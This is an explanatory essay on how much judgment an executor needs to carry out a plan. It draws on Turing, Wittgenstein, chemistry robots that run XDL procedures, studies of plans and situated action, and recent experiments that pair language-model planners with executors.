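Given 1011 (eleven), the person changes the last two digits to 0, changes the next digit to the left from 0 to 1, and stops, leaving 1100 (twelve). The person doesn't need to know that this was addition. There is only one thing to do at every point, so the plan has one refinement and leaves log₂ 1 = 0 bits of freedom.

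Turing also described calculation without referring to states of mind. In his description, a person carries out one step at a sitting and then leaves a note explaining how to continue. The note must contain enough information to carry out the next step and write the next note. A different person could do each step, and none of them would need to know the purpose of the calculation.

Turing (1950) wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that a human computer following fixed rules "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail". A clerk under such rules has to carry on even after noticing that they are producing a negative number of patients. Removing the clerk's judgment therefore also removes a chance to catch the planner's mistakes.

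The 1936 paper also mentions "choice machines", which stop at certain points until someone outside chooses how they should continue. Turing explained how to replace one with an automatic machine when the task is to search for proofs. If every choice is between 0 and 1, a series of choices with a 1 written in front can be read as a binary number. The choices 1, 0, 1 become 1101, or 13. The automatic machine then tries the series for 1, 2, 3 and so on. Nobody has to choose, because the machine tries every series. Like backtracking, this method suits calculation but not actions that an executor can't undo.

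The computer scientist Donald Knuth later listed the requirements for an algorithm in the textbook *The Art of Computer Programming*. One requirement, definiteness, is that each step must specify exactly what to do in every case. Knuth contrasted this with recipes, which can include instructions such as "add a dash of salt" for a trained cook. Another, effectiveness, is that a person could in principle perform each operation exactly, in a finite time, with pencil and paper.

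A planner can remove every choice from a step and still leave the executor with no mechanical method for carrying it out. For example, a step might require the executor to determine whether any machine it is given will ever print a 0. The question has one right answer for each machine, but Turing proved that no single procedure can find it for every machine.

### The argument that rules are never enough

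Several philosophers have argued that applying rules always takes more than rules. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant distinguished knowing a rule from judgment, the ability to recognise which cases fall under it. A doctor may know all the rules of medicine and still fail to see which one applies to a particular patient. Another rule for recognising such patients wouldn't help, because the doctor must also recognise when to apply that rule. Kant concluded that people can improve their judgment with practice but cannot learn it as a set of rules.

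Suppose a shop owner tells a clerk to round every bill to the nearest penny. A bill of 2.345 is exactly halfway between two pennies, so the owner adds that halves round up. Then a customer returns the goods, and the clerk has to record −2.345. "Up" could mean −2.34, the higher number, or −2.35, the larger refund. Another rule would settle this case but might leave some other case open.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a regress of this kind in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to attack the idea that people act intelligently by consulting rules first. Consulting a rule also takes intelligence, because people can pick the wrong rule or misapply the right one. If every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of consulting, nobody could ever start. Ryle was writing only about intelligent action and accepted that people do other things from habit or drill, so his regress doesn't show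 that a well-drilled clerk needs judgment.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains a more radical problem. A pupil learns to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues it correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that the series continues in the same way. The pupil understood "add 2" as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, and so on", and every example up to 1,000 fits both readings. In general, any action can be interpreted as following the rule.

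Writing a rule as a table does not remove the need for judgment. Wittgenstein pointed out that a person could read a table straight across or diagonally. Arrows in the margin could show which way to read it, but the person might then need a rule for reading the arrows.

Applied to plans, the argument is that a rule covers many cases without describing each one, and it assumes that an executor must interpret the rule before applying it to a case. Any instruction for interpreting the rule is another rule that must be interpreted. Since no executor can follow an endless series of rules, it must eventually rely on a judgment that the plan didn't supply. If all this were true of every executor, even the three lines for adding one would need judgment.

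### Where interpretation stops

One reply is that machines don't interpret their instructions. Turing gave the example of an instruction to add the number stored in position 6809 to the number in position 4302, which a machine might hold as 6809430217. The 17 at the end stands for this kind of addition. No part of the machine works out what 17 means, because engineers have built it so that these digits trigger the addition.

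The argument therefore fails as an objection to mechanical execution, but the designer still has to decide what 17 should do. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke stressed the designer's role. Suppose a gear slips and an adding machine gives 5 as the sum of 68 and 57. The machine's parts, including the slipped gear, caused that result. To call that result a malfunction, we have to refer to what the designer meant the machine to do.

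A machine does something definite even in cases its designer never considered. A shop's billing program will round −2.345 to either −2.34 or −2.35, while a clerk might stop to ask the owner which to use. The machine's design lets it act without judgment, but doesn't ensure that it does what the planner wanted.

Wittgenstein argued that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, since otherwise each interpretation would need another. Their grasp of the rule shows in what they do when they follow it or break it. Someone who has learned to add 2 writes 1,002 after 1,000 without consulting anything. If asked to justify this, they soon run out of reasons and can only say that this is what they do. Likewise, signposts guide people only because there is an established custom of following them.

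If Wittgenstein is right, a human computer can follow Turing's rules without judgment, because training has attached an action to each symbol, much as wiring does in a machine. This works only where people respond to training in the same way. Trained people respond alike to 0 and 1, and Turing's limits on the number of symbols and squares mean that they only have to recognize things of that kind. A plan that calls for "a suitable lender" still requires judgment, because experienced brokers can disagree about which lenders are suitable.

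A machine may not share people's customs, so its designer has to build in or train the responses that a clerk learns at school. Testing these responses may not be enough, because a program trained on examples could, like Wittgenstein's pupil, agree with people in every case that anyone checked and differ in the next one.

Dennett replies in *Brainstorms* (1978) by explaining how something with judgment could consist of parts that have none. To explain how people recognise faces, one can imagine dividing the work among several clerks in the head, and dividing their work in turn, until the remaining clerks only have to remember whether to answer yes or no, which a switch can do. Each clerk must be less capable than the whole person, because a clerk who could recognise faces alone would leave the ability unexplained. The series comes to an end because each level of clerks needs less intelligence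 than the one above.

A task can require intelligence as a whole even though none of its smallest steps do. Knowing this doesn't tell a designer how to divide up a particular task. People worked out the steps of addition long ago, but nobody has a comparable list for choosing a suitable lender. Training a language model to choose a lender avoids the need for such a list, but the designer may not know how the model chooses.

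A plan can require judgment from the language model carrying it out, even though the computer running the model works mechanically. The computer does only arithmetic, which Turing's clerk could do by hand with enough paper and time. But a model told to "secure funding" may compare the consequences of a loan and an investment, and choose between them on that basis.

A plan cannot contain everything needed to carry it out, as the regress argument shows. The executor has to supply the rest through wiring, training or custom. A step is therefore mechanical for a particular executor if that executor already has a fixed response to every case the step covers.

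### Wash with brine, dry and concentrate

Chemists who use robots have to spell out these responses. Programs can plan which reactions lead to a desired molecule, but *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* (2025) notes that turning such a plan into a laboratory procedure still takes people a lot of work. They must decide what order to add the ingredients in, what temperatures and durations to use, and how to purify the product.

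Even published procedures leave out much of this detail. The chemistry paper *Convenient syntheses of 2-acylamino-4-halothiazoles and acylated derivatives using a versatile Boc-intermediate* describes in one sentence the final treatment of its extracts (solutions of the product in an organic liquid). The chemists washed the extracts with saturated brine, dried them over anhydrous sodium sulphate and evaporated the liquid below 30 °C.

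A chemist told to wash an extract with brine, dry it over sodium sulphate and concentrate it would know what to do. Washing means shaking the extract with brine (strong salt water), which draws out water and water-soluble impurities, and then letting the two liquids settle into layers. The sodium sulphate absorbs the remaining water. Concentrating means evaporating the organic liquid, which leaves the product behind.

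*A universal system for digitization and automatic execution of the chemical synthesis literature* (Mehr, Craven and colleagues, 2020) describes how to turn written synthesis procedures into commands for a robot, using a language called XDL. The robot, the Chemputer at the University of Glasgow, moves liquids between vessels with pumps and valves. A program called SynthReader matches the text against 16,582 patterns and converts it into XDL steps, which a chemist corrects in an editor. A compiler then combines the corrected steps with a map of the robot's vessels, pumps and heaters to produce commands for that machine.

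One example in the SynthReader paper is an instruction to add 125 mL of acetic acid with stirring and heat the mixture at 87 °C for 15 hours. The text gives the amount, temperature and duration. SynthReader specifies that the acid goes into the reactor, and the chemist can choose in the editor whether to keep stirring during the heating. The compiler finds the flask of acid, a route through the valves, and a heater that can reach 87 °C.

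The sentence about brine needs more additions. Suppose the product is dissolved in ethyl acetate, a common solvent. With invented values where the sentence has none, a simplified XDL version might be:

```
<Separate purpose="wash" solvent="brine" solvent_volume="50 mL"
    repeats="1" product_phase="top" from_vessel="reactor"
    separation_vessel="separator" to_vessel="flask"/>
<Transfer from_vessel="flask" to_vessel="evaporator"
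    volume="all" through="sodium sulphate"/>
<Evaporate vessel="evaporator" temp="28 °C"
    pressure="100 mbar" time="30 min"/>
```

The table shows where a Chemputer could get everything it needs to run these steps.

| What the robot needs | In this example | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Washing liquid | Saturated brine | Published sentence |
| Volume of brine | 50 mL | Chemist |
| Number of washes | One | Chemist |
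| Vessels | Reactor, separator, flask, evaporator | Compiler, from the map of the robot |
| Mixing speed, mixing time and settling time | Standard settings | Robot's software, unless the chemist changes them |
| Layer that contains the product | Top | SynthReader, from a table of physical properties |
| When to stop draining the brine | When conductivity drops | Sensor, using a rule set by the robot's designers |
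| Drying agent | Anhydrous sodium sulphate | Published sentence |
| Amount and container of drying agent | One filled cartridge | Chemist who sets up the robot |
| Evaporation temperature | 28 °C | Chemist, within the sentence's limit of 30 °C |
| Evaporation pressure | 100 mbar | Chemist |
| When to stop evaporating | After 30 minutes | Chemist |
| Pump speeds and routes | Several for each transfer | Compiler |
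| Cleaning of the shared tubes | Between transfers | Compiler, using rules about which chemicals are compatible |
| Correct contents in each bottle | Brine in the brine bottle | Chemist who connects the bottles |

Some of these values depend on one another. Ethyl acetate floats on brine, but dichloromethane, another common solvent, sinks. A chemist who changed the solvent without changing "top" to "bottom" would have the robot keep the brine and discard the product. The University of York's *extraction and washing*, a guide for students, warns that throwing away the wrong layer is irreversible and advises keeping every layer until the end. The XDL version would need an additional instruction to keep them all.

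A chemistry robot can separate brine from ethyl acetate without being told how much brine will settle at the bottom. It drains the separator past a sensor, and because brine conducts electricity much better than ethyl acetate, a drop in conductivity marks the boundary. *Digitization and validation of a chemical synthesis literature database in the ChemPU* (Rohrbach, Šiaučiulis and colleagues, 2022) describes the robot as a finite state machine, in which the program and the sensor readings determine each change of state. This resembles Turing's human computer, whose next operation depends on a state of mind and the symbols in view. Reacting to a sensor needs no judgment if someone has fixed the reaction to every reading in advance, though the contents of a flask can still behave in ways that person didn't expect.

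"Separate" is a coarse step for a robot that works by moving pumps and valves, but the robot's software contains a fixed rule for expanding the step, so the robot has nothing to decide. A plan can therefore be short and still be carried out mechanically. In *Universal chemical programming language for robotic synthesis repeatability*, Rauschen, Guy and colleagues (2024) needed only about 50 lines of XDL per reaction.

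A familiar phrase can leave out an important choice. For example, "dried using sodium sulphate" fits both of the following methods. A team in Vancouver had its robot pump the solution into a flask of the drying agent and out through a filter. When colleagues in Glasgow ran the same procedure, the robot's detailed code and map helped them see that this wasted some of the product. They replaced the flask with a cartridge in the tubing, and the yield rose from 59 to 71 percent.

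Fixing a value in advance can also make the result worse. Chemists often dissolve a solid in the "minimal amount" of solvent, adding a little at a time until the solid dissolves. The version of XDL that Rauschen and colleagues used required a fixed volume, which could dilute the solution too much and lower the yield. Adding solvent until a sensor detects no solid would also be mechanical, but someone would have to supply the sensor and the rule.

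### Who fills the gaps

Hammer, Leonov and colleagues (2021) note in *Chemputation and the Standardization of Chemical Informatics* that most published procedures leave out details a robot needs, such as how fast to stir or add an ingredient, and that "room temperature" may be too vague. Rohrbach and colleagues took many procedures from *Organic Syntheses*, a journal that has independent chemists repeat each procedure before publishing it, but they still had to develop some of these further before a robot could run them. Translating the procedures into XDL exposed the gaps, but people had to fill them, often by running the procedure, measuring the product and changing the code. The team translated 103 procedures and successfully tested 53 of them on the robot.

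Language models can now do some of this work. *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation augmented by large language models* (Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-4o-mini extracted 717 procedures from scientific papers and the larger GPT-4o handled the later stages. The system classified 427 procedures as ready to run, 89 as general templates and 201 as missing information. The researchers checked a sample of 39 classifications by hand and found only about two-thirds correct, so these totals are rough.

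The system also guessed missing values. It turned an instruction to add a liquid drop by drop into a transfer lasting ten minutes, and estimated how much liquid would bring a mixture to the right acidity. A German procedure required lifting a flask halfway out of an oil bath. The robot could not do this, so the system lowered the temperature from 65 to 50 °C instead. To find this substitute, it had to use information about the purpose of the lifting.

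In another case, a paper called for 30 extractions with ethyl acetate, and the system changed this to three because 30 looked like a mistake. The reaction then failed, but it also failed when a chemist followed the published procedure closely, so the change may not have caused the failure.

In these cases the system exercised judgment when it wrote the XDL, so the robot needed none. Any mistake in the translation would become part of the robot's instructions, so Pagel and colleagues checked that the code was valid XDL, had a language model compare it with the original text, and simulated it on a model of the robot. In a test on 150 procedures, 99.3 percent of the translations were valid XDL and 94.7 percent passed all three checks.

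A translation could pass the checks and still be wrong. When the researchers removed the databases of earlier translations and chemical facts, the system produced code that passed but set the temperature too high for boiling a methanol solution. A robot could have carried out that instruction exactly as written.

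## Why a detailed plan may still need interpreting in the actual situation

A chemist has already connected the right bottle of acetic acid to the Chemputer, so the machine does not have to find it. In a place that nobody has prepared this way, an executor has to find the things named in its plan and notice what has changed since the planner wrote it.

In *What are plans for?* (1988), a memo from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Agre and Chapman argued that AI researchers had overlooked this work because they thought of plans as computer programs.

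### Programs and directions

In what Agre and Chapman call the plan-as-program view, a plan is a set of primitive actions, such as PUT-ON(A, B), with instructions about their order. A smart planner writes the plan, and a "dumb" executor performs the actions, checking only the conditions that the planner listed. The executor has no other information about the task, never rearranges or substitutes anything, and returns control to the planner if something goes wrong.

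In the alternative, plan-as-communication view, a plan is more like directions from a friend. The executor knows roughly what it is doing and why. It keeps deciding what to do next by consulting the plan along with what it can see and what it remembers.

Agre gave three people who did not know the area a single sentence of directions from a flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. The directions were to turn left out of the door, go to the end of the street, cross straight over Essex Street, turn left up the hill and take the first street on the right. All three found the station. Essex Street had no sign near that corner, which bothered them, but they all crossed it correctly. They knew which hill was meant because they could see only one from there. They also had to walk around a fence that the directions left out, and to realise that a driveway did not count as the first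 right.

Agre and Chapman also filmed people playing arcade games in pairs. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually didn't turn at once. There might be a wall on the left until the next doorway, or a monster on the right that would shoot a player who turned away from it. If the only possible turn was obviously to the right, a player might assume that their partner had mixed up "left" and "right". Viewers generally agreed that the players had carried out the instruction, though an executor that followed it literally would have walked into the wall.

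Agre and Chapman concluded from cases like these that every plan relies on countless things that its planner and executor both understand. Three successful walks and some video games cannot establish that for every plan, but they show that a sensible executor can manage with a coarse plan, and that part of what the executor adds is knowledge of its surroundings.

### Four objections to plans as programs

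Agre and Chapman made four objections to the view that a plan is a program, and only one is mainly about the plan's level of detail. A dumb executor needs its planner to spell everything out, but real activities involve too much detail for any planner to do so. With a smarter executor, the planner can write coarser steps and leave some decisions until the executor can see how things have turned out. Ready-made routines, such as the Chemputer's "separate", also allow shorter plans, but each routine is hard to write because it has to work in whatever circumstances arise.

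Another objection is that planning becomes too hard to compute. Writing a plan that is certain to work is like writing a program automatically, and no procedure can solve every problem of that kind. Finer steps can make the search longer, but the objection is about how hard it is to produce a plan at any level of detail, not what the executor must do with it.

Agre and Chapman also objected that the world changes in ways the planner did not predict. If someone is going to the kitchen to fetch a pen, the kitchen door may be closed, or there may be another pen on a desk just outside it. A planner can add a branch for any event it foresees, as long as the executor can detect it. But an executor can easily miss the pen on the desk, because nothing has gone wrong.

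More detail can make a plan more vulnerable to change, because finer steps tend to rest on more assumptions. If a plan depends on ten independent assumptions that each hold 99 percent of the time, all ten hold together about 90 percent of the time. With a hundred such assumptions, all of them hold together about 37 percent of the time. Some researchers had their executors return to the planner for a new plan whenever the current one failed. Agre and Chapman compared this to driving a car and changing direction only after hitting something.

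The remaining objection is that someone has to match the words in a plan to things in the world. PUT-ON(A, B) may be a primitive action, but the executor still has to know which block is A. Agre and Chapman remark that this would be easy if every object had a bar code. Without bar codes, telling apart suitcases at an airport or turns on a highway can require almost any kind of knowledge. Finer steps do not help. If the planner replaces PUT-ON with "grip A", "lift A" and "lower A onto B", the executor still has to know which block is A.

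### First-time users of a photocopier

Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) examines this matching in detail. Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed people using a large photocopier for the first time. Some worked in pairs, so their conversation showed what they thought was happening.

A computer attached to the copier asked about the job, such as whether the original was bound and whether the user wanted two-sided copies. It used the answers to select a plan, then displayed the plan's steps one screen at a time. The designers assumed that people who followed these instructions were carrying out the plan. They also assumed that users had understood everything on the screen if the copier's sensors detected the expected change.

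The program chose the next screen by working backwards from the last step of the plan until it found what the users still had to do. This sometimes worked very well. When two users repeated a job to make the copies smaller, their original was still on the glass with the cover closed, so the program skipped the instructions for placing the original and went straight to the Start button.

At other times the program's instructions didn't match what the users thought they were doing. To copy a bound document, users had to open a large part of the machine called the Bound Document Aid, put the document on the glass, and slide a smaller "document cover" over it. Several users mistook the whole Bound Document Aid for the document cover and closed that instead. The program detected that the aid was closed and displayed the instruction to open it. The users took the change of screen as a sign that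 they had done the right thing. One remarked that she hadn't slid anything to the left, only "banged it down".

The screen explained how to grasp the cover and what it was for, but the users needed to know which part it was. The word "slide" had been on the screen all along, but some users escaped the loop only once they paid attention to it and looked for a part of the machine that could slide.

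In another case, two users wanted four copies of a multi-page document. The instruction was to put all the originals in the feeder, but they put in only the first page. The sensor detected paper, and the copier made four copies of that page. When one user then replaced it with the second page, the program displayed an instruction to remove the original. The user thought they were starting on page two, but the program had finished the job and needed the feeder to be empty. Suchman found no sign that the users had read the instruction to load all the pages, so clearer wording might not have helped.

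Suchman compared plans to maps. A mapmaker can leave out most of the landscape because the traveller can see it, but the traveller has to work out how the map corresponds to what they see. In her study of a photocopier's help program, users could look at the machine and the paper, while the program had only a few sensor readings.

The copier was an early machine with crude sensors, and Suchman deliberately chose beginners, so the study doesn't show how often such trouble occurs. *Can plans and situated actions be replicated?* (Rooksby, 2014) discusses a repetition of a study from Suchman's book and notes that the book was a naturalistic analysis, not a scientific text. Someone who repeats such a study can look for similar misunderstandings, but there is no original failure rate to check.

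### Plans that respond to circumstances

Suchman also thought that a canoeist who plans a course through rapids effectively abandons the plan once in the water and relies on skill. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, replied that anyone likely to abandon the plan would be foolish to attempt the rapids, and that stunt performers often describe their work as 99 percent planning. They saw most plans as strategies for choosing each action using current information, rather than as fixed sequences. A good plan for the rapids includes a route and ways to recover after drifting off it.

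They illustrated the difference with two programs for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One program keeps a list of goals in memory and never checks the state of the puzzle. If somebody moves a disk while the program is running, it cannot recover.

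The other program looks for the largest disk not yet on the target peg and moves it there if the rules allow. If not, it finds the largest disk in the way and tries to move that to the remaining peg first. It can continue even after someone has interfered, because it has rules for working out the next move from any position, not because it has a more detailed list of moves than the first program.

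Those rules work because it is easy to find the largest disk on three pegs. Vera and Simon acknowledged that recognition is often much harder. "If the road curves to the left, turn to the left" is a simple rule, but a driver can apply it only after elaborate visual processing has detected the curve. They also described Jill Larkin's study of people making coffee, in which 70 of 100 errors happened because the equipment hid something important, such as whether the pot was already full. A longer recipe could have told people to look inside the pot, but it would not have made the contents visible from outside.

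Suchman did not deny that plans are useful. Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* quotes her as saying that people "definitely" make plans and refer to them, but must actively apply them to their circumstances. Her dispute with Vera and Simon was largely about whether people do this by processing symbols, and on either view the executor still has to apply the plan.

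### Opening a door

Suppose a delivery robot reaches the step "open the door" in a corridor with three doors. Each door may have hinges on the left or the right, a knob or a lever, and a push or a pull opening. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 cases. If the planner writes "open the door to room 12" and the robot can read the numbers on the doors, eight cases remain.

The planner could write a branch for each of them. One might begin, "If the hinges are on the right, there is a lever and the door opens towards you, press the lever, pull, and step back". The planner could then break each branch into fifty small movements of the robot's arm and wheels. Suppose each branch works only for its own kind of door, and the robot makes every movement perfectly. Its chance of opening the door then depends on how well it can recognise the three features:

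| Plan | Robot guesses all three features | Robot gets each feature right 90% of the time | Robot always gets them right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight branches | 12.5% | 73% | 100% |
| Eight branches, each with fifty small movements | 12.5% | 73% | 100% |
| One branch, for a door the planner has already checked | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The four hundred small movements make no difference to the robot's chances. Knowing what kind of door it is would help, but the planner can know this only if it has a reliable description and nobody changes the door in the meantime, and the robot would still have to find room 12.

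The robot has a fixed response to every case but can't tell which case it is in. This problem differs from the regress of rules, because the robot needs no further rule for applying its responses. Adding more features would also lengthen the plan very quickly, as it would a table of funding methods. Chapman reports a similar objection by Matthew Ginsberg to "universal plans", which specify what to do in every possible situation and therefore grow exponentially.

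A robot with a good camera and a well-trained vision system might recognise all three features. If it already knew how to open each kind of door, it could then work from the instruction "open the door" alone. The robot's own abilities would have solved the problem without any extra detail in the plan.

### Preparing the surroundings

People can also make recognition easier by changing the surroundings. The building's owner could fit every door with the same lever and hinges, make them all open the same way, and put a bar code on each. The robot would then need only one routine and a scanner. Factories do something similar with fixtures, clamps that hold every part in the same position. A robot arm can then weld at fixed coordinates without finding the part, so its plan can consist entirely of movements.

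This method moves recognition to the person who attaches the bar codes or loads the clamps. If that person puts the code for room 12 on room 14, the robot will open the wrong door. The robot may also fail as soon as it leaves the prepared area. Vera and Simon describe robots built by Chuck Thorpe and colleagues that could navigate laboratories and classrooms but failed badly outdoors. The researchers had to rethink every aspect of the task to build Navlab, a vehicle that could drive itself on roads.

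Parts of "secure funding" are already standardised. Companies have registration numbers and many banks have online forms, so a simple program could send an application to the right bank and match the reply to it. But a registration number only identifies the lender, and doesn't show whether its terms would stop the clinic from treating people who cannot pay. Banks design their forms to learn about borrowers, not to give founders this kind of information about the lender.

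The founder could send every lender a form asking for the interest rate, the payment date and whether the contract restricts which patients the clinic may treat. A program could easily compare the answers, but someone at each lender would have to decide whether a clause counts as a restriction, and a lender that wants to make the loan has a reason to answer no.

### Letting a simple device make corrections

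Feedback can also reduce how much an executor needs to recognize. A plan could try to keep a room warm by running the heater for twenty minutes every hour, based on the weather forecast, but the room would get cold if somebody opened a window. A thermostat that turns the heater on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C can make up for an open window, a cold night or a room full of visitors without identifying any of them, because it only measures the temperature.

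The delivery robot can use feedback too. If it can't tell whether a door opens with a push or a pull, it can push gently and then pull if the door doesn't move. That leaves only two features to recognise, so its chance of success rises from 12.5 to 25 percent if it guesses them, and from 73 to 81 percent if it gets each right 90 percent of the time. But a locked door doesn't move either, so the robot would need another way to tell that the door is locked.

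The copier's program had the same weakness. Its feedback checks worked as long as each sensor reading had only one likely explanation. A single page in the feeder gave the same reading as a complete document, so the program could not detect that a user had loaded only one page by mistake.

Feedback that corrects one step can also disrupt the rest of the plan. Vera and Simon describe Phoenix, a simulation of firefighting in Yellowstone National Park. Its bulldozers reflexively move away from approaching flames within seconds, but the planner does not register the move until its next routine check. If the plan was for two bulldozers to meet beside the fire and one has moved away, the plan will fail.

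For "secure funding", the obvious measure is the balance of the clinic's account. A program could apply to one bank after another until the balance reached 500,000. It would keep going after refusals and slow replies, but it would stop at 500,000 whether the money came from the investor or from an honest loan. The balance also changes only after the founder has signed an agreement, when it may be too late to correct a mistake. Feedback works better for smaller tasks within the step, such as sending a reminder if a bank hasn't replied in ten days, or converting a file if the bank's website rejects its format.

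The planner might therefore add a rule against signing any contract that restricts which patients the clinic may treat. Suppose a bank then offers a contract that requires the clinic to earn an average of at least 80 per visit. The contract doesn't mention patients who cannot pay, but the clinic could meet this condition only by turning most of them away. The rule forbids signing, but the executor has to recognise that the rule applies. The planner could explicitly ban minimum earnings, but the next contract might have the same effect by limiting unpaid bills. Adding detail removes the choices that a planner can foresee, but the executor still has to recognise which foreseen situation it is in, or that it is in none of them.

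## Experiments with more and less detailed plans

*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentCARD, a set of tests for teams of language models. One model writes a plan, and another model (or a second copy of the first) carries it out using tools such as search functions and file readers. The planner is instructed to write a "decision-complete" plan, one that requires "ZERO judgment calls" from the executor. Each step has to name a tool, give its exact arguments and explain how to handle the result, including a tool failure.

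If the planner succeeds, the executor has only mechanical work left, and any model that can operate the tools should do about equally well.

### How much each role matters

Jiang and colleagues tried all four ways of assigning a weaker and a stronger model to the two roles. In one comparison, the models were Qwen3.5-4B and the larger Qwen3.5-27B. FinanceBench consists of questions about financial documents, and MedAgentBench consists of tasks that involve looking up information in a medical records system.

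| Planner | Executor | FinanceBench | MedAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| Stronger | Weaker | 20.0% | 88.0% |
| Weaker | Stronger | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Stronger | Stronger | 57.3% | 92.0% |

The benefit of a better planner can depend on which executor it works with. Jiang and colleagues therefore average the benefit over both executors, which for two roles gives what game theorists call the Shapley value. On FinanceBench, the planner's contribution is

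½ · (20.0 − 28.7) + ½ · (57.3 − 60.0) = −5.7 points,

and the executor's is

½ · (60.0 − 28.7) + ½ · (57.3 − 20.0) = +34.3 points.

The two add up to 28.6 points, the difference between using the weaker model in both roles and using the stronger one in both. On MedAgentBench, the same calculation gives 29.0 points for the planner and 3.0 for the executor. Jiang and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that the medical tasks mostly depend on picking the right function to call, while the financial tasks take many steps of finding and extracting figures.

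These values depend on which models are compared. When Jiang and colleagues replaced MiniMax-M2.7 with the stronger GLM-5.1, the executor contributed only 6.0 points on FinanceBench and the planner contributed none. The executor mattered even more in software repair, where the success rate with plans written by GPT-5.4 ranged from 11.8 to 76.2 percent depending on which of eight models carried them out.

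So the plans for FinanceBench and software repairs did not make executors interchangeable, possibly because the plans were not decision-complete. A planner told to make every decision still needs the information to do so, and these planners started with only the task and a list of tools. In one FinanceBench run, the planner wrote an average of 634 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, while the executor read 239,071. If a company's accounts contain two different revenue figures, a planner that has not opened them may be unable to specify which to use because it has not seen that there are two.

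The executor also had instructions to work out any value the plan had not supplied and to try a different tool or argument if a call failed. AgentCARD scores the final answers and their cost but does not count the decisions a plan leaves open.

A further experiment suggests that some plans did have faults the planner could have avoided. Jiang and colleagues added a third model that checked each plan for missing parts, vague arguments and steps that relied on results no earlier step had produced. With one pair of models on FinanceBench, this raised accuracy from 53.3 to 62.7 percent. But the checker may have corrected bad decisions as well as supplying missing ones. On a test of general tool use, one of the models used as a checker made results worse.

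The other possible reason is incompetence. An executor told to divide one figure by another can misread a digit, even when the plan leaves nothing for it to decide. A more detailed plan might help such an executor by breaking the work into easier steps, but removing choices would not help.

The MedAgentBench result is also ambiguous. The executor may have mattered little because the plans were complete, or because both executors could easily do whatever the plans left to them.

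### Separating choices from mistakes

A researcher could separate these explanations by letting one model make the open choices and another perform the actions. People would first go through each plan and mark every point where two competent executors could follow it correctly and still act differently. At each marked point, the model responsible for choices would add its decision to the plan, and the other model would carry it out. Suppose one set of plans gave these invented results:

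| Makes the open choices | Performs the actions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | Weaker model | 30% |
| Stronger model | Weaker model | 50% |
| Weaker model | Stronger model | 35% |
| Stronger model | Stronger model | 60% |

The averaging Jiang and colleagues used for planners and executors also works here. Better choices contribute ½ · 20 + ½ · 25 = 22.5 points, and better actions contribute ½ · 5 + ½ · 10 = 7.5. Most of the stronger model's advantage would then come from decisions the planner left open.

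The researcher would repeat this with coarser and finer plans for the same tasks. If finer plans settle more of the decisions, better choices should contribute less and less, falling towards zero, while better actions could contribute as much as before. A plan with no marked points should also work as an ordinary script. If the script fails where both models succeed, the models were probably making choices that nobody had marked. Some of those choices arise only when something unexpected happens, so the people marking them would need to read records of the runs as well as the plans.

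### What OpenAI asks a plan to settle

OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025) gives instructions for the plans that Codex, the company's software agent, writes and carries out. The planner must write for a reader who has never seen the project and has only its files and the plan. One instruction is "Do not outsource key decisions to the reader." If something is ambiguous, the planner has to settle it and explain the decision.

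The instructions cover all six kinds of choice that a step can leave open:

| Choice | What the plan should contain |
|---|---|
| Method | Which libraries and modules to use, and why |
| Order | Milestones that someone can check one at a time |
| Object | Full file paths, function names and the folder in which to run each command |
| What counts as done | Behaviour that a person can observe, with the expected output |
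| Limits on damage | Backups or safe alternatives for destructive operations |
| Failure | How to retry or undo a step that stops halfway |

A plan must also begin by stating its purpose as something a user will be able to do once the plan has been carried out. OpenAI warns against describing a feature so literally that the resulting code runs but does nothing useful. An executor that knows the purpose is more likely to notice this problem, but it is no longer goal-blind.

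OpenAI tells the planner to lean towards "under-specifying incidental implementation details" and tells the executor to resolve ambiguities without asking the user. This is safe for details that are incidental, as the name of a temporary file usually is. But the planner has to decide which details are incidental, and one that has never read the tax rules might wrongly include how a billing program rounds amounts.

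According to OpenAI, a very similar document has enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. OpenAI does not compare this with shorter plans, so it is unclear how much the detail helped. Codex also revises the plan as it works and records each new decision, so the final plan may contain many decisions that Codex made only after seeing the results of earlier steps.

### Four ways to write a plan

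Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) tested different forms of plan in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, using a framework they call PlanAhead. They first ran an agent without a separate planner on 381 tasks on test websites. The agent attempted each task five times with each of five models, and the researchers kept the 158 tasks that it failed all 25 times.

For each of these hard tasks, a planner saw the goal and a screenshot of the first page, then wrote a plan that it could not revise. An executor then had up to 30 actions to carry out the plan. The plan was either a numbered list, a checklist of conditions to meet in any order, a descriptive paragraph, or pseudocode (an informal version of a computer program). Three models each served as both planner and executor, making nine pairs, and each pair tried every task five times with each format.

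The best combination was GPT-4.1-mini writing numbered lists for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It solved 10.7 percent of the tasks at least once and succeeded in 47 percent of its runs on those tasks, so about 5 percent of all its runs succeeded. The worst combination solved 2.5 percent of the tasks at least once. Together, the planning systems solved 45 of the 158 tasks.

Zambrano and colleagues credit planning with these successes because the agent without a planner had never solved the tasks. However, some may have come from repetition alone. If that agent had a 1 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt, it would fail all 25 attempts 78 percent of the time, and the task would count as hard. The nine pairs and four formats gave each task 180 more attempts. If the plans did not help at all and the chance stayed at 1 percent, there would still be an 84 percent chance of at least one success.

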